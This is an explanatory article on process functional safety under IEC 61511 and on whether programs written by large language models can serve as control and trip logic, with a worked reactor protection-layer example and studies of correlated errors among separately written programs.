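# Can LLM-Designed Industrial Control Logic Meet Process Functional Safety Requirements?

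## How process plants guard against hazardous events

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works, paper mills and gas-fired power stations, make their products by chemical and physical change. Many hold flammable or toxic material at high temperature or pressure, and industrial computers keep those temperatures and pressures within limits. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when needed. The main international standard for it in these industries is IEC 61511, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) developed from IEC 61508, a general standard for all sectors.

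IEC published the standard in 2003 and replaced it with a second edition in 2016. The full 2003 text is public in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), an identical national edition. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is the second edition with one amendment. It keeps the 2003 framework and adds requirements on managing changes and on security risks.

Large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text and program code from written instructions, have begun to do some of the engineering for these systems. They write controller programs, draw control diagrams from plant descriptions and choose settings for control loops. Whether this work can meet functional safety requirements depends a good deal on where in the plant it is used.

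### One control loop, one scan

A reactor with a water-cooled jacket might need to keep its contents at 80 °C. A sensor in the vessel measures the temperature, and a transmitter sends the measurement as an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets outputs. The program compares the reading with the set point of 80 °C and calculates how far to open the cooling-water valve. The valve moves, the temperature changes, and the sensor measures the new temperature. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines a loop by these same parts: sensors, controller, actuators and the communication between them.

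The PLC works in a fixed cycle, the scan. Lundteigen (2026), in *Hardware and Software Logic*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides it into three steps:

1. The controller copies its inputs into a block of memory, so that the program works on one frozen set of measurements.
2. It executes the program on those stored values, in a configured order.
3. It writes the results to a second block of memory, updates the physical outputs from there, and holds them until the next cycle.

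*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the automation company ABB, gives 100 to 1000 milliseconds as an example of the cycle time. With a 500-millisecond cycle, if the temperature jumps just after the program has read its inputs, the program reads the new value half a second later and can take up to another half second to update the output. If two parts of a program set the same valve, the later one normally prevails. Lundteigen adds that high-priority tasks can interrupt the cycle and change shared data, which leads to inconsistent behaviour if these tasks are handled carelessly.

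Engineers write these programs in languages defined in the IEC 61131-3 standard. Structured Text is a textual language that resembles Pascal. In a function block diagram, the engineer connects ready-made graphical blocks, such as a PID controller, which acts on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Large plants often use a distributed control system, in which many controllers share the work, each running its own tasks at its own interval.

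### Control and protection

The loop just described belongs to the basic process control system (BPCS), which runs the plant in normal operation. A hazardous plant also has a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate system of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state. On the reactor, the SIS might have its own temperature transmitter, controller and feed shut-off valve. It would close the valve when the temperature passes 110 °C. Each protective action like this is called a safety instrumented function (SIF), or trip.

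*Introductory Topics* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the control system as continuously active and most safety systems as dormant until a "demand", an abnormal event that requires them to act. A fault in the cooling loop tends to show up in production, but a feed valve that has seized open may go unnoticed until the trip has to close it. Plants therefore run proof tests, which exercise the safety function to reveal hidden faults.

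Plants keep the BPCS and the SIS apart partly because the SIS has to protect against BPCS failures. Suppose a reactor had only one temperature transmitter and it stuck at 80 °C. As the reactor heated up, the control program would not open the cooling valve further, and a trip that used the same transmitter would never act. One broken device would have caused the upset and disabled the protection. The 2003 edition allows some sharing. If a plant has not qualified its BPCS to the standard, the BPCS must be separate and independent enough not to compromise the integrity of the SIS. If the failure of a shared device would place a demand on the SIS, an analysis must confirm that the overall risk is acceptable.

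The same edition limits how much analysts may rely on an ordinary BPCS in a safety calculation. They may not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than 0.00001 per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. If they count the BPCS as a protection layer, the risk reduction they claim for it must be less than a factor of 10. These limits apply however well the program is written. To claim more, a plant must build the BPCS to the standard's requirements. The 2016 edition expanded the rules on using the BPCS as a protection layer.

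An interlock is logic that blocks or forces an action while a stated condition holds, such as keeping a feed pump off while the reactor level is high. It can be part of either the basic process control system (BPCS) or the safety instrumented system (SIS). The code may look the same in both, but the evidence an engineer must produce for it differs greatly.

### The safety life cycle

IEC 61511 organizes the work as a life cycle, from the first concept of a plant to the removal of its safety system. It starts with an assessment of hazards and risks. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines how each part of a plant could deviate from its design and what would result. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand describe a leader who prompts the team with guide words and process parameters. For the reactor, the guide word "more" and the parameter "temperature"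 would lead the team to consider a loss of cooling and a runaway reaction.

The next step is to allocate safety functions to protection layers. Many companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probabilities of the layers. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) explains that LOPA determines whether the layers meet an organisation's risk criteria and how much further risk reduction a scenario needs. If the reactor's layers are not sufficient, the remaining risk reduction becomes the target for a trip.

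The safety requirements specification (SRS) then states what each SIF must do, how fast and how reliably. The contents listed in the 2003 edition include the safe state of the process, the trip points, the expected rate of demands, the response time, the interval between proof tests, the rules for bypassing and resetting the function, and the highest tolerable rate of false trips. An entry for the reactor might require the feed valve to close within five seconds of the reactor reaching 110 °C and stay closed until an operator resets it.

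Designers choose the hardware and write the program from this document. In every phase, engineers verify by analysis or test that the phase's output meets its requirements, for instance that the program implements the SRS. There is usually a factory acceptance test at the supplier's premises before installation. After installation, engineers validate that the complete SIS, from sensor to valve, meets the SRS in all respects. Before the hazards are present in the plant, an assessment team with at least one senior member from outside the design team must also judge the functional safety achieved.

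Lundteigen defines validation more broadly than the standard does. Her definition includes checking whether the requirements are right, because verification can confirm that a system meets an incomplete or wrong specification. If the reaction runs away at 105 °C and the SRS specifies a trip at 110 °C, a generated program that implements the SRS faultlessly will pass every check against it and still fail to protect the reactor.

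During operation, staff carry out the proof tests and compare the actual number of demands with the number the analysts assumed. Any change other than a like-for-like replacement must be documented, reviewed and approved. If an engineer asks an LLM to rewrite a trip program because one threshold has changed, the LLM may also alter many other lines, and those changes need the same documentation, review and approval.

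### How much risk reduction a trip must provide

The standard measures a trip that acts on demand by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of the PFD, so a trip that fails on one demand in 200 has a PFD of 0.005 and reduces the frequency of the event by a factor of 200. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a range of required PFD values.

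| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 1 starts at a risk reduction factor of 10, which designers may not claim for an ordinary BPCS. The 2003 edition says that single SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industry and that designers should avoid them where practicable by changing the process or adding other layers. Functions that act continuously are rated on a separate scale, in dangerous failures per hour, which normally also suits a trip that faces more than one demand a year.

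A SIL applies to the whole safety function. Suppose the reactor's transmitter has a PFD of 0.002, the safety controller 0.0001 and the shut-off valve 0.005. A failure in any one of them can defeat the trip, so the values add up to roughly 0.0071, which is in the SIL 2 range. The valve accounts for most of that total. The controller contributes very little, and its figure covers only the hardware.

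### What counts as an independent protection layer

In *Introduction*, Lundteigen and Rausand present a plant's safeguards as the layers of an onion, with the process design at the centre, followed by control, prevention, and mitigation of the consequences. The model assumes that each layer is independent of the others. Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only under that assumption, so LOPA credits only an independent protection layer (IPL), which is a safeguard that can stop a hazardous event regardless of what caused it or what other safeguards do.

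Under a common set of tests, an IPL must be specific, independent, dependable and auditable. GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies nearly the same criteria to a low-level alarm on a high-pressure separator, a vessel in which a controller maintains the liquid level. If the level falls too far, gas under pressure can escape into downstream equipment and rupture it.

- It is specific, because it measures the liquid level, the very quantity that signals this hazard.
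- It is independent, because it has its own connections to the process and its own BPCS hardware, apart from the controller that failed.
- It is dependable, or "capable" in GE's wording, because it is available at least 90 percent of the time, which amounts to a PFD of no more than 0.1.
- It is auditable, because staff can inspect it routinely.

Other lists are stricter or longer. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand counts a layer as independent only if it can be shown to have no potential for common cause failures with the other layers claimed, and he requires dependability to cover design mistakes as well as worn-out parts. The glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists seven attributes, including access security and management of change. By Rausand's definition, GE's check of connections and hardware is incomplete,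 because two controllers with separate wiring may still run programs that contain the same mistake.

Primatech, a process safety consultancy, points out that a safeguard may be an IPL for one hazard scenario and not for another, and that mistakes in qualifying safeguards are common. For example, a high-temperature alarm in the reactor's BPCS could pass the tests when the upset begins with a cooling-water pump stopping, but it fails them when the upset begins with a failure of the transmitter that supplies the alarm's reading.

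### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61511 classes events such as transmitters drifting, valves sticking and circuit boards ageing as random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, but a large population of similar valves fails at a fairly steady rate, and engineers calculate PFDs from such rates. A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design or programming. It recurs whenever its conditions recur until someone corrects the mistake, even if the device is repaired or replaced. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Failures and Failure Classification* that IEC 61508 classes software faults as systematic.

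A program written by an LLM can add only systematic failures, because program text does not wear out and the hardware ages at the same rate whoever wrote the program. Suppose the generated trip compares the reactor temperature with 1,100 °C instead of the 110 °C specified in the SRS. The trip will fail on every demand, even on new hardware. A second, identical controller would run the same program and fail at the same moment. An LLM can give different answers to the same request, so chance affects whether the error arises, but only until the engineer loads one version into the controller.

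The safety of generated logic is hard to state as a number. In *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand connect the numerical bands of the SIL table with random hardware failures. But the 2003 edition's definition of safety integrity also covers systematic failures, and a serious program error can defeat a trip even if its hardware comfortably meets SIL 3. Lundteigen considers the probability of software failure difficult to estimate, and in many cases impractical or impossible. She instead describes a strategy of avoiding errors and using tools and processes to detect those that occur.

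A benchmark score does not give the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a safety function. A generator that solves 98 of 100 programming tasks has not achieved a PFD of 0.02, because the score is the proportion of tasks solved, whereas the PFD is the proportion of demands on which one installed function fails. The reactor trip with the wrong threshold has a PFD of 1, whatever the generator's score.

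### Where the work of an LLM can enter

LLM output can reach a plant's safety by at least seven routes, and the requirement differs from one to the next.

| Place | What an LLM would supply | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Loop tuning | Settings for a PID controller | No SIL; poor settings can cause upsets and so more demands on the trips |
| BPCS logic | Programs for normal operation | No SIL; analysts treat its failure as a possible cause of hazardous events |
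| BPCS interlocks | Logic that blocks or forces an action | Risk reduction credit below 10, and only if the interlock qualifies as an IPL |
| Alarms | Thresholds and messages for operators | Credit only if the alarm is independent of the cause and the operator has time to act |
| SIS logic | The program of a trip | The full safety life cycle, at the SIL stated in the SRS |
| Tests | Test cases for any of these programs | Ability to expose errors, including misreadings of the SRS |
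| Hazard studies | Deviations, causes and proposed safeguards | Completeness; a hazard that the team misses gets no trip |

Requirements increase most sharply between logic for the basic process control system and logic for the safety instrumented system. In the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, Marszal explains that a safety program must be modular, no more complex than its function needs, and structured so that engineers can test it and trace its parts. Tests and hazard studies don't control equipment directly, but an error in either can do as much harm as an error in the safety program. Weak tests let a faulty program through, and a gap in the hazard study carries over into the safety requirements specification, against which engineers later check everything else.

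All of these routes allow an LLM to work offline, before its output reaches the plant. In Spec2Control, for example, Koziolek and colleagues describe a workflow in which an LLM drafts control logic, interlocks and alarms from a written plant description while a control engineer supervises. The engineer can correct and test the program before deploying it, and the controller then runs it on every scan without the LLM. People can read such a program, simulate it, analyze it formally and freeze the approved version. An LLM that controlled a live plant would itself turn each new set of measurements into a valve position. It would always have to answer within the time the process allows, and an engineer would have no finished program to approve before the valve moved.

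## Protection layers written by one model in a reactor example

The water-cooled reactor described above can serve as an example for a full layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Its reaction gives off heat (it is exothermic). If cooling stops, the contents heat up, the reaction speeds up, and the pressure can burst the vessel. Suppose the company tolerates at most one burst in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 per year. This target and all other reactor figures below are illustrative.

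### The calculation with independent layers

The event that starts the scenario is a failure of the cooling loop, which the analysts expect 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Three layers can still prevent a burst:

- An alarm sounds at 95 °C and an operator opens an emergency cooling valve by hand. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the alarm and the operator together is 0.1.
- A trip closes the feed valve at 110 °C. Its PFD is 0.005, in the SIL 2 range.
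- A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Its PFD is 0.1.

The analysts calculate a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.000005 a year, or once in 200,000 years. The reactor meets its target, since this is half the maximum frequency allowed.

On paper, the layers are well separated. The alarm and the cooling loop both run in the basic process control system (BPCS), but the alarm has its own thermocouple (a temperature sensor) and input card. The trip has its own thermocouple, controller and valve in the safety instrumented system (SIS). The relief valve has no program.

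### What a plant may claim for its control system

Two of the four numbers describe the BPCS, and IEC 61511 limits both. Under clause 8.2.2, the loop's assumed failure rate can't be lower than 0.00001 per hour, or about 0.09 a year, which most companies round up to 0.1.

Marszal concedes that this rate is pessimistic for hardware, since a plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year. He defends it on the grounds that a loop with a lower claimed rate would fall in the SIL 1 range for continuously acting functions, and the plant would have to build it to the standard. He also argues that plants tend to control changes to ordinary loops loosely, so human mistakes, such as leaving a loop in manual mode, are more common there.

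Clause 9.3.2 sets the limit on the alarm. The second edition allows a risk reduction of exactly 10, which the 2003 wording excluded, so an alarm with a PFD of 0.1 strictly satisfies only the second edition.

Under Clause 9.3.4, the analysts may count at most one BPCS layer if a BPCS failure starts the scenario, and at most two if something else does. If an engineer adds a BPCS interlock that closes the feed at 100 °C, the analysts may count only one of the alarm and the interlock for a failure of the cooling loop. They may count both for a mechanical failure of the cooling-water pump. Marszal bases these limits on fault tree analysis, which accounts for shared components. Two BPCS layers that share only a processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents a factor of 1,000.

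The reactor passes all these tests because they concern what goes through the BPCS, and the trip does not. The results do not depend on who or what wrote the programs, but authorship can matter under clause 9.3.5, which requires BPCS layers to be independent enough that the claimed risk reduction is not compromised. A note to that clause lists application programming and engineering tools among the shared items an assessor can consider. An LLM that writes programs for both the BPCS and the trip is, on any ordinary reading, a shared engineering tool. Clause 9.4 extends the assessment to common cause failures among all the protection layers, and between those layers and the BPCS. Such failures must be sufficiently unlikely compared with the integrity the layers need. The clause gives no figure for "sufficiently", but the figure is easy to work out for a particular reactor.

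### One misreading in three programs

A thermocouple is a pair of wires of different metals, joined at the tip, that produce a small voltage that depends on temperature. When it burns out, the circuit opens and the electronics drive the reading to one end of the range. In this example, the reading goes to the bottom, 0 °C. If the vessel was running at 80 °C, a sound program treats the sudden drop as an instrument fault, warns the operator and brings the reactor to a safe state.

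Now suppose one LLM writes the programs for the loop, the alarm and the trip from a plant description that gives the range of the instruments but does not mention burnout. All three programs treat 0 °C as the temperature of a cold reactor. The accident could then unfold as follows:

1. A hot spot in the vessel burns out all three thermocouples, which sit in the same liquid.
2. The cooling program receives 0 °C and closes the cooling-water valve, as it would for a cold reactor.
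3. The real temperature passes 95 °C. The alarm program compares 0 with 95, and no alarm sounds.
4. The real temperature passes 110 °C. The trip program compares 0 with 110, and the feed valve stays open.
5. The pressure rises until the relief valve opens or the vessel bursts.

Separate wiring doesn't protect against a cause that reaches every sensor. Marszal gives a comparable case in which two flow transmitters have separate connections to a pipe, and both connections plug because the same fluid runs past them. Correct programs would each detect a fault, so the burnout would still be survivable, but the shared misreading removes that safeguard from all three.

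Let b be the fraction of initiating events in which the misreading defeats the alarm and the trip together. In those events, the two layers provide no protection. In the rest they fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, as before. The loop frequency times the PFD of the relief valve is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the vessel bursts with a frequency per year of

0.01 × [(1 − b) × 0.0005 + b].

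If b is 1%, this is 0.01 × (0.000495 + 0.01), or about 0.0001 a year, ten times the target. The 1% of initiating events with the shared error contribute about twenty times as much risk as the other 99%. To meet the target, the expression in square brackets must be at most 0.001, so b must be at most about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

An expensive hardware upgrade that cuts the trip's PFD tenfold, to 0.0005, would lower the frequency at b = 1% only from 0.000105 to 0.0001005.

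The limit on BPCS credit contains some of the damage, because the analysts never claimed more than a factor of 10 for the alarm. If the misreading stayed inside the BPCS and disabled only the alarm, the frequency would be at most 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.00005 a year, five times the target. The alarm and the trip together are credited with reducing the risk by a factor of 2,000, and an error that spans both systems can remove all of that reduction.

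### A generated loop that fails more often

The cooling loop's failure rate of 0.1 a year is also questionable. Marszal stresses the word "assumed" in clause 8.2.2, because companies take the figure from a corporate standard without examining the particular loop. A generated loop program could fail more often because of faulty logic or poor tuning. If it fails once a year, every result rises tenfold.

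| Loop failures per year | b | Burst frequency per year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.000005 | half |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00001 | equal |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.000105 | about 10 times |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 5 times |
| 1 | 1% | 0.00105 | about 100 times |

If failures occur yearly, no value of b meets the target. Even with fully independent layers, the trip would need a PFD of 0.001, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

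Still, a loop that fails every year is easier to discover, because after a few years the plant can replace the assumed rate with a measured one. The plant gets no such evidence about b until an accident happens. To show with 95% confidence that b is below 1 in 2,000, a company would need about 6,000 initiating events without a joint failure. At one event every ten years, that is 60,000 years of reactor operation.

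Butler and Finelli make the general form of this argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, for software with far stricter targets. They conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at the reliability those targets require. A simulator could produce 6,000 loop failures fairly quickly, but we would learn little about b from them unless the simulation included burnt-out thermocouples in realistic proportion.

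### A gauge and its backup switch at Buncefield

Real plants have lost a measurement and its backup together for reasons other than software. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the safety and environmental regulators, the display of the tank gauge stopped rising at 03:05, although the tank kept filling. Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, all depended on that gauge, so none sounded.

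A separate high-level switch should then have closed the inlet valves. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor that installed the switch had apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, and the switch did not work. The tank began to overflow at about 05:37. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the explosion shortly after 06:00 injured over 40 people.

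The three alarms amounted to one layer at most, which the usual independence check would find. The switch is more instructive because it had its own hardware and still failed at the same time as the gauge. The two faults were different, but both arose under the same management. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, and nobody had responded effectively. The mistake about the padlock was also a misreading in the sense used here. A contractor that misunderstands a part can repeat the mistake on every switch it installs, much as a model can repeat an error about thermocouples in every program it writes.

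The gauge system had a function that could have exposed the false reading. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, an operator could enter the intended movement of a tank's contents, and the system could raise an alarm if the actual movement differed. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912. A constant level reading while petrol flows into the tank should raise the same suspicion as a reading of 0 °C from a working reactor.

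### Programs written apart that fail together

Long before LLMs, software engineers studied whether separately written programs share mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The expected benefit comes from multiplying failure probabilities, as in LOPA. If two versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, both fail on one input in a million.

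Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at universities in Virginia and California to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran it on one million more inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

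Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, puts the expected number of inputs with shared failures at about 127 if the programs had failed independently.

In a sharper example from the table of joint failures, one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. The California program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so independent failures would have overlapped on fewer than one input on average. If the Virginia program had controlled an alarm and the California program a trip, the trip would have given no protection whenever the alarm failed.

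About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry, not to the specification, which an earlier project had tested and corrected.

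In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, a later study of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found apparently different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult in several parts of the solution. Similarly, the reactor's three programs do different jobs but could all fail on the same burnt-out sensor without containing the same faulty line.

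Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some critics had misstated what the two experimenters did. The experimenters had studied one problem, using programs of at most about 1,000 lines written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded only that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than theory predicts, and that anyone who calculates it has to include dependent errors.

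### Shared errors among language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with LLMs in place of the students. Five coding agents (LLM systems that write, run and correct programs), using 23 models between them, wrote programs to the original specification in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs, a far better record than the students'. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

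Most of the shared failures come from the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The same mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' models. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs out of the million.

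In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest tasks in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest or smallest permitted values, the figure was 72%. A burnt-out thermocouple creates this kind of edge case because it drives the reading to the end of its range.

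Studies outside programming find the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

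These figures are not values of b, because the programming studies compare versions of one program, while the reactor's loop, alarm and trip are different programs that depend on the same kind of sensor. Shared errors might be rarer because the programs do different jobs, but all three would come from one plant description and possibly from one conversation with one model, which is less separation than in any of the experiments. The studies do rule out a LOPA's default assumption that b is zero until someone shows otherwise.

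### Whether different authors restore independence

Engineers don't have to use one model for every protection layer. The easiest remedy is to vary the prompt, but this does very little. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. They had the programs vote in groups of five and measured what share of the improvement expected from independent failures the voting achieved.

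| Make-up of the groups of five | Share of the expected improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Different programming languages | 44% |
| Same prompting strategy | 42% |
| Different prompting strategies | 44% |

Using different models helps most, but still achieves less than half of the possible improvement. Groups drawn from the two models with the least similar failures did better, reaching 69%. Yet no pair of models was more reliable than the best single model. On the legal benchmark, the best single model also beat a majority vote of 15 models, answering 91% of items correctly against 84%. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, none of the accepted programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed. On this evidence, a plant gains at least as much from choosing a good model as from mixing several.

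Ron and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. When every possible group of three from their 48 programs voted, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original mean. Voting easily removes an outlier like that but not a mistake that two of the three voters share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. In a plant, the alarm and the trip also each act alone instead of voting, and the protection depends on at least one of them being right.

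Studies disagree about whether stronger models fail in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models resembled those of other models less. The second result is closer to the reactor example because it concerns programs, but the study left out the largest models of the time. Neither programming study covers models released in the second half of 2026. Those models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind in total, which would lower b even if they shared every mistake that remained.

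The other remedy is to let a human engineer write the trip and leave the loop and the alarm to the LLM. This avoids the strongest source of correlation, using two programs from the same model. It does not guarantee independence, because human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other, and the students in the 1986 experiment shared half their faults. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) attributes the overlap between human and machine mistakes to training data, since models learn from human programs that contain mistakes. If the specification omits burnout, the engineer and the model also work from the same incomplete document. An engineer who starts from the model's draft, or reviews one, is even less independent. None of the experiments above paired human programs with generated ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

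NASA (2022) warns, in a training document on common cause failures in software, that the degree of dissimilarity between versions, and so the degree of protection, "is not usually measurable". A company can therefore require different authors as a sensible precaution, but it has no sound basis for putting a number on the added protection in the LOPA.

Invented figures can illustrate how far using different authors could reduce shared errors. Suppose 2% each of alarm programs and trip programs misread a burnt-out thermocouple. If the authors err independently, both programs would be wrong in 1 plant in 2,500. If one model writes both and repeats its mistake half the time, both are wrong in 1 plant in 100. If a second model writes one of the programs and repeats the mistake a quarter of the time, both are wrong in 1 plant in 200.

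If one initiating event in 50 burns out all the thermocouples, b is 2% in every affected plant and the vessel bursts about 0.0002 times a year, twenty times the target. Having different authors write the programs makes affected plants rarer but no less dangerous. If one plant in 100 is affected, the average b is 0.0002, which is within the allowance of 1 in 2,000, so the plants meet the target on average even though the burst rate at the affected plant is far above it.

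That reactor would benefit from a test that disconnects each thermocouple and checks that the alarm sounds and the feed valve closes. Someone has to think of that test, and the model that wrote the programs may be a poor choice. In PLCWorld, which runs generated programs against a simulated plant, a generated program and the properties meant to check it contained the same misreading.

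## What IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 ask of a program and its tools

IEC 61511 already requires tests much like the one with the disconnected thermocouple. Clause 12 of Part 1 covers SIS application programs, the logic that a plant's engineers or contractors write to turn sensor readings into trips. The tests it lists include failure conditions. Marszal, who has contributed to the US committee for the standard since 1994, describes sending the controller a 0 milliamp signal, when a working transmitter sends 4 to 20, and checking that the program detects the fault. Generated trip logic that treats a burnt-out sensor's signal as a low reactor temperature would fail such a test, as long as the tester knows what the trip should do.

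The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment, so an LLM-generated trip has to meet that text today. The committee is simplifying clause 12 for the next edition because Marszal and others consider it too elaborate for the way plants actually write programs.

### From specification to program

Clause 12.2.2 requires the programmer to check, before programming starts, that the safety requirements specification (SRS) is comprehensive, unambiguous, understandable and consistent. Someone must resolve any deficiency and, if that changes the requirements, analyse what else the change affects. In the Kenexis episode on this clause, Marszal takes it to mean that the programmer should not have to guess or assume anything. If the SRS doesn't mention burnout, an LLM can easily fill the gap with an assumption that nobody sees and still produce a complete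 program. An engineer can ask it to list the gaps first, but then has to judge whether the list is complete.

The program design must cover all the SIS logic in every operating mode and be traceable to the SRS. For the reactor, an engineer should be able to find the logic that closes the feed valve at 110 °C and the requirement behind each piece of logic. If an LLM added an automatic reset that reopened the valve once the reactor had cooled to 100 °C, no requirement would support it. It would also break clause 12.2.5, which requires the process to stay in the safe state until a reset, even through a power failure, unless the SRS directs otherwise.

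Extra logic, such as a diagnostic that a model adds without being asked, increases the verification work even when it is harmless. Plants often put some non-safety functions in the safety controller, such as an alarm for a valve that has not moved when commanded. Clause 12.2.4 treats all of this code as part of the SIS and requires both assessment and tests to show that it cannot interfere with a trip.

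When engineers divide a program into modules, the design must describe how the modules interact. Marszal describes a module that takes three readings and trips if two of them agree. If a program calls it for three pressure transmitters and then for three temperature transmitters, pressure values left in the module's memory can contaminate the temperature vote. The design must therefore list the global variables, which any part of the program can read or change, and explain what protects them. Most engineers avoid this problem by using the controller vendor's ready-made voting block, but an LLM that writes its own voting block reintroduces it.

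Some code runs so rarely that its faults stay hidden for years. Marszal recalls a 1994 failure at Mont Belvieu in which code running for the first time switched control to a backup controller with an outdated program, and flames shot out of the plant's flare. The general requirements of clause 12 cover start-up behaviour, and Marszal argues for strict revision control of programs. Both matter more when an LLM can generate a new version of a program in a minute.

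### Languages that limit the programmer

IEC 61511 distinguishes three kinds of programming by how much freedom they give the user. In a device with a fixed program language, such as a smart pressure transmitter, the user can change settings but not the program. A limited variability language lets the user combine a restricted set of functions. Ladder logic (a graphical language modelled on relay circuits) and function block diagrams are the usual examples. A full variability language, such as C or JavaScript, lets the user program anything the processor can do.

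Clause 12 runs to about five pages and covers only programs in limited variability languages, for functions up to SIL 3. For a trip in a full variability language, or any SIL 4 function, developers must follow IEC 61508, whose entire third part covers software. IEC 61508 also applies to a function block whose inner code is in a full variability language, even if an engineer then uses the block in an ordinary diagram.

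The restriction makes some dangerous faults hard to create. A C program can enter an infinite loop and hang the controller, so the trip never acts. Marszal points out that vendors of safety controllers prevent this in limited variability languages. He counts Structured Text among these languages only as a "maybe", if the vendor has built an editor for it into the programming software. His caution makes sense because standard Structured Text has loop statements, and only the vendor's restrictions stop a programmer from writing an endless loop.

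LLMs handle plain text best, but safety programs are mostly graphical. Marszal has not tried an LLM on a safety controller but thinks models will inevitably write text that software turns into diagrams. A restricted language would limit the structural errors a model can make, but it would not catch a trip set at 1,100 °C instead of 110 °C, because both are valid numbers.

### Review, tests and records

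Under clause 12.5.2, a competent person who was not involved in the original development must review the program and its documentation. The engineer who wrote the prompts and corrected the draft was involved, so someone else must do the review.

Verification must also show that the program meets the SRS and has no unintended functions. The tests must exercise all parts of the program over a representative range of data, check timing and sequence, and include a run on the actual controller hardware. A separate check covers the mapping of inputs and outputs, because a correctly programmed trip gives no protection if it reads the wrong terminal. If a test leads to a change in the program, engineers must first analyse which other parts the change affects and what they need to verify again. The records must include passed and failed tests, the versions of the program and the test tools, and the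 names of the people who did the work.

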